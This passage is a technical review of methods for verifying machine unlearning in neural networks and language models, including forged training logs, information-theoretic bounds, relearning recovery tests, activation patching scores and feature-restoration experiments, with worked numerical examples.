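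*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that must prove it has retrained a model without a user's data. The company hands over a training log listing the weights after every step and the batch of examples used in each step. A verifier repeats the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small distance ε of the recorded weights. The verifier has to allow some error because different hardware gives slightly different results.

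The company can cheat by keeping the weights and changing the batches listed in its training log. Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its prediction, and the loss is half the squared error. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, a batch with targets 12, 4 and 2 moves it to 0.6, because the targets average 6. A batch with targets 5, 6 and 7 also moves it to 0.6. If a user asks the company to remove the 12, the company can list the second batch instead, and the log will still pass.

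Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If the company can forge every step that used the data, the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check which procedure the company ran.

Their proof that forgeries exist assumes that the examples come independently from one distribution, that each step averages over a batch, and that ε is above zero. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, the chance that a batch of b examples misses the average update by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). Larger batches are therefore easier to forge. But a forged log needs every step to succeed. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a 10,000-step log succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. The strongest version of the theorem avoids this problem by letting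 the company choose its batch size and collect unlimited data.

They also forged individual steps for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out the example to be forgotten, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around 0.000001. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001.

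These errors are small, but so is one image's effect on a training step. With their learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 1,000, an image whose gradient has length 1 moves the weights by 0.00001. If the network already classifies the image well, its gradient may be a tenth of that length or less, which makes its contribution no larger than the forging error. The information about an image could therefore lie within the error that the verifier tolerates.

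The argument is sound as a warning about proof, but it doesn't apply to recoverability. Forging doesn't change the weights, so a model that could name Carmen Montenegro's genre before the forgery can still do so afterwards, and anyone can check by asking it. Two models with identical weights are equally easy to recover facts from, whatever their histories, so the weights determine whether the knowledge is recoverable. Someone still has to test the model to find out.

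Forging also shows only that training without the data could produce certain weights, whereas the formal definition of unlearning concerns how probable those weights are. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could match the probabilities too, by choosing how often to draw each batch. But the company would then be choosing batches to imitate a run that used the forgotten data, which is not the same as training in the same way on the retain set. This supports their point that someone has to inspect the procedure. They apply this point even to certified removal, where an auditor would still need to confirm that the company ran the certified algorithm.

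An audited procedure can show that a company stopped using a document, but the model may still contain the fact because it learned it from other documents. A recovery test can show that the fact is still there without identifying which document it came from.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions of unlearning based on retraining generally can't be audited. It replaces the unknown retrained model with a test of statistical independence, and proves that a model that passes the test while preserving utility has achieved approximate unlearning. The test concerns outputs, so it doesn't directly address what further training could restore.

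### How much information is left?

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) are more optimistic about what weights can establish. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, they derive an upper limit on how much anyone could learn about the forget set from the unlearned weights, whatever method they used.

Their method can move the weights, and it then adds random noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation s on every weight, the limit for a given random seed is

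(distance from the unlearned weights to the retrained weights)² / (2s²),

averaged over seeds. The two sets of weights must come from training runs with the same seed, and the distance is measured before the noise. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

This distance is measured from the retrained weights, so it can differ from the size of the update. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0, retraining would set it to 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If unlearning leaves the weight at 0, the limit is 9/2 = 4.5 nats. Moving the weight to 3 lowers the limit to zero and removes all the information. Moving it to −3 is an equally large update, but it raises the limit to 36/2 = 18 nats, four times the limit with no update.

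The limit depends on the noise. Without noise, it is infinite unless the unlearned weights exactly match the retrained ones. Calculating the limit also requires the retrained weights or a good approximation to them. Golatkar and colleagues approximate them by assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic nearby and that training is stable, so that removing a few examples changes the result only slightly. To make training more stable, they start from a network already trained on related images.

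Their simplest method for deep networks only adds noise, mostly to weights that matter little for the retained images. They tested it on a small image classifier that had to forget 100 images from CIFAR-10:

| Model | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained reference | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Original plus noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

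The noisy model took longer to relearn the forgotten images than models from simpler methods, and its relearning time was closer to the reference model's. But the upper limit on the information it still held about those images was 33,400 nats, or about 480 bits per image, and a label that picks one of ten classes needs only 3.3 bits. The limit is therefore too high to rule out that the network still held every label, though the network may have held far less information than the limit allows.

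The calculation is much harder to use at the scale of a language model. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiments, the retrained reference for 20 authors was 3.3 away from the original 1-billion-weight Llama model. Equal noise added to every weight of the original would need a standard deviation of 2.3 to bring the limit down to 1 nat. That is almost 600 times the noise that lowered the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's MMLU score by nearly 5 points. Using the same seed might make the distance much shorter, but even a distance of 0.1 would need noise of 0.07, about 18 times what Qwen received. Noise aimed at particular directions could do less damage, but finding those directions takes more information about the retrained model.

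Another test compares a model's outputs, rather than its weights, with those of a retrained model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) does this with a model trained on new facts and then made to forget some of them. One group of methods tried to restore the model's earlier behaviour on the forget set, for example by subtracting the weight change produced by training on that set alone. The other group used gradient ascent and NPO. Among models that had forgotten equally well, the restored models' outputs had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 2 to 4 from the retrained model's, compared with 5 to 7 for the others. So models with equal forgetting scores can differ in how closely they resemble a model that never learned the facts, although this comparison doesn't show which would relearn them faster.

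### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for removal much as Siddiqui and colleagues did, by retraining the model on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. But they studied facts that a model learned in its initial training, so retraining a reference model without those facts would be too expensive.

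The researchers chose facts that are almost impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If a model has lost them all, teaching it some of them shouldn't help it with the rest. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups of 157 questions, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so the test didn't depend on the original wording.

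They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. Their main measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods and all three datasets of facts from initial training.

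The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 80 per cent and the unlearned one 70.4, the rate is 88 per cent. But a model that only guesses among four options would score 25 per cent and have a recovery rate of 31 per cent. If we count only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model's rate falls to 83 per cent. This is still strong evidence of suppression, provided that the facts are independent and hard to guess.

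Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

Another dataset paired random names with birth years, which the model learned through fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35 per cent. The original model can't score above 100 per cent, so both unlearned models must have scored below 35 per cent after retraining. A control model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. The margin of error for these scores was as large as 5.5 points, so the unlearned models did about as poorly as the control.

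These two models could be counterexamples to claim 1 if their weights moved only a little, but Deeb and Roger don't report how far the weights moved. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easy to reverse. If so, unlearning may look more robust on TOFU and MUSE, which also teach the facts by fine-tuning, than it would be for knowledge from initial training. Unfortunately, those are the benchmarks that supply retrained references.

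Deeb and Roger tested how much it proves when retraining fails to bring facts back, using a model in which they knew the birthdays were still present. They taught the birthdays by training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent, so the test detected the hidden knowledge even though the unlearning had suppressed only certain people's birthdays.

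But the test relies on the recovery of one fact helping the model recover others. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring one person's birthday might not help restore another's. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test might then detect none of the hidden knowledge, even though all of it remained.

### Transplanting activations

Activation patching looks for the knowledge without retraining anything. It copies activations from one model into another and checks whether the second model can still use them. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) turn this into a score between 0 and 1, using TOFU's original model and retrained reference:

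1. Give the original model a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the key words of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its activations with the retrained reference's at the positions that predict those words. Record how much the log-probability falls, and call this the reference drop.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get the unlearned drop.
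4. Divide the unlearned drop by the reference drop, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for every layer and average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger reference drop. Leave out layers where the reference drop is 0.05 or less.

A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations disrupt the answer as much as those of a model that never learned it. A score of 0 means they disrupt it no more than the original model's activations would.

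In one example, an unlearned model trained to prefer "I don't know" was asked a question whose answer is "historical fiction". At the last layer, the reference model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.713, dividing its probability by about 5.5. The unlearned model's activations lowered the log-probability by only 0.436, dividing the probability by about 1.5. The ratio of the two log-probability drops is 0.25, and the score across all layers was 0.21, so most of what the original model used to answer remained in the unlearned model.

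The logit lens, which Patil and colleagues used to extract edited facts, led to the opposite conclusion on the same example, with a score of 0.80. It reads each layer directly, so it can miss information that unlearning has moved into an unfamiliar form. Patching first runs the activations through the original model's remaining layers, which can still decode some of what the logit lens misses.

Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that hadn't. The score correctly ranked 97 per cent of the pairs made up of one model from each group. It was about 0.50 for a model trained without half of the forget set, and 0.15 for one trained without a tenth. Forgetting can also be very uneven within one model. After training to answer "I don't know", one model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts.

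A low score is good evidence of suppression, because the retrained reference serves as the control at every layer. A high score is harder to interpret, because anything that makes the activations unreadable to the original model, including general damage, will raise it, and the cap of 1 hides any excess. The unlearned model also started as a copy of the original, whereas the reference was trained separately. Part of the reference drop might therefore come from a mismatch between the reference and the original rather than from missing knowledge.

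A high score also doesn't show that relearning will be slow. Lee, Kim and Jo trained the unlearned models and the reference model for one epoch on the forget set and compared how much their scores changed. Models classed as unlearned by their original scores changed about as much as the reference model. But this test measures only changes in the score, so it doesn't rule out that these models relearn the forgotten text faster than the reference model does.

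Without a retrained reference, one can skip step 2 and rank models by the unlearned drop alone. On 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. But without the reference, nobody can tell whether even the top-ranked model has removed the knowledge.

### Putting the original features back

The importance of the control is clearest in a test of image classifiers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, made classifiers forget a whole class, such as birds, and then tried to restore it from inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. They picked out the features that respond to the forgotten class, and changed each one in the unlearned model to

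unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value).

The original value comes from running the original model on the same image. If accuracy on the forgotten class returned, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. These are results for one of the layers they tested, in per cent:

| Method | Birds in CIFAR-10: before, then after | Gas pumps in Imagenette: before, then after |
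|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 6.0, then 100.0 | 0.0, then 95.9 |
| L1 Sparse | 0.0, then 99.4 | 0.0, then 96.9 |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0, then 0.0 | 0.0, then 0.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0, then 99.4 | 0.0, then 99.0 |

The retrained reference recovered as completely as SCRUB and L1 Sparse did, so by the definition of removal, this test gives no evidence that either method only suppressed the class. Jang and colleagues disagree. Their reference started from a network already trained on a large general set of images, and they argue that its features for birds survived from that earlier training. This concern is reasonable if the goal is for the network to lose the whole concept of a bird, but the right reference would then be a network never trained on images of birds.

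The test also supplies much of the signal it recovers. If a feature has the value 5 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 41, about eight times the original value. If accuracy returns, the later layers can still turn a strong signal for "bird" into the right label, but the unlearned network might not be able to produce that signal itself. The zeros for EU-K show that its later layers no longer respond to the signal, but its earlier layers might still recognize birds.

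In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, L1 Sparse was among the methods that best resisted relearning, yet this test restored the forgotten class almost perfectly. The two tests used different networks and forget sets, but they also measure different things. Siddiqui and colleagues trained on retained images and gave the network nothing from the original model.

### Scattered activations

*The Geometry of Ignorance* looks for signs of knowledge without a second model. It replaces the identifying name in a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, then subtracts the activations for the anonymous question from those for the original. The difference should reflect what the model associates with the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter otherwise.

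To measure this, the researchers average the differences within each of ten batches of questions, scale each average to length 1, and take the mean squared distance between pairs of these scaled averages. Identical directions give a score of 0, and directions at right angles give 2. Across ten language models, the score averaged 1.2 points higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter.

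This separation is large, but missing knowledge may not be its only cause. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors, since each author has only 20. The directions for the TOFU questions might therefore scatter even in a model that could answer them all. A reference model retrained without the chosen subject would make it possible to compare the same questions with and without the knowledge, but the study has none because the researchers consider retraining a large model too expensive.

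The study compared scattering with how well several attacks worked on about 45 unlearned models. Models with more scattering tended to show less recovery when the attacker put worked examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). But when the attacker altered the activations directly, models that scored higher on a related measure of scattering tended to show more recovery (+0.48). So apparent ignorance could be a sign of resistance to one attack and of vulnerability to another. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in recovery unexplained.

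A tight cluster after unlearning is a reason to suspect that knowledge remains. For instance, gradient ascent eliminated the overlap between one model's answers and the correct ones but barely changed the model's scattering. An attack would still be needed to show that the knowledge was recoverable, and wide scattering doesn't rule out recovery.

### Do these scores say more than distance?

These four studies of recovery and internal traces don't include the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights in their main comparisons. Lee, Kim and Jo compare 20 measures, including one based on how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, but not weight distance. *The Geometry of Ignorance* measures distances between activations.

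One result hints indirectly that larger weight changes go with higher depth scores. When Lee, Kim and Jo included their depth score in choosing the best settings for NPO, the chosen learning rate rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and the depth score rose by 0.2. A higher learning rate usually moves the weights farther. But this comparison covers only two models, and the second was chosen partly for its high depth score.

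Their 150 models would allow a proper comparison because they all started from the same original, cover eight methods and a range of learning rates, and have a retrained reference. Someone could calculate each model's L2 distance from the original, relearn the forget set in all of them and in the reference, and check whether the depth score still predicts recovery among models that moved equally far. The same data would show whether the score partly measures distance, as it might if activations from a more heavily changed model are simply harder for the original to process.
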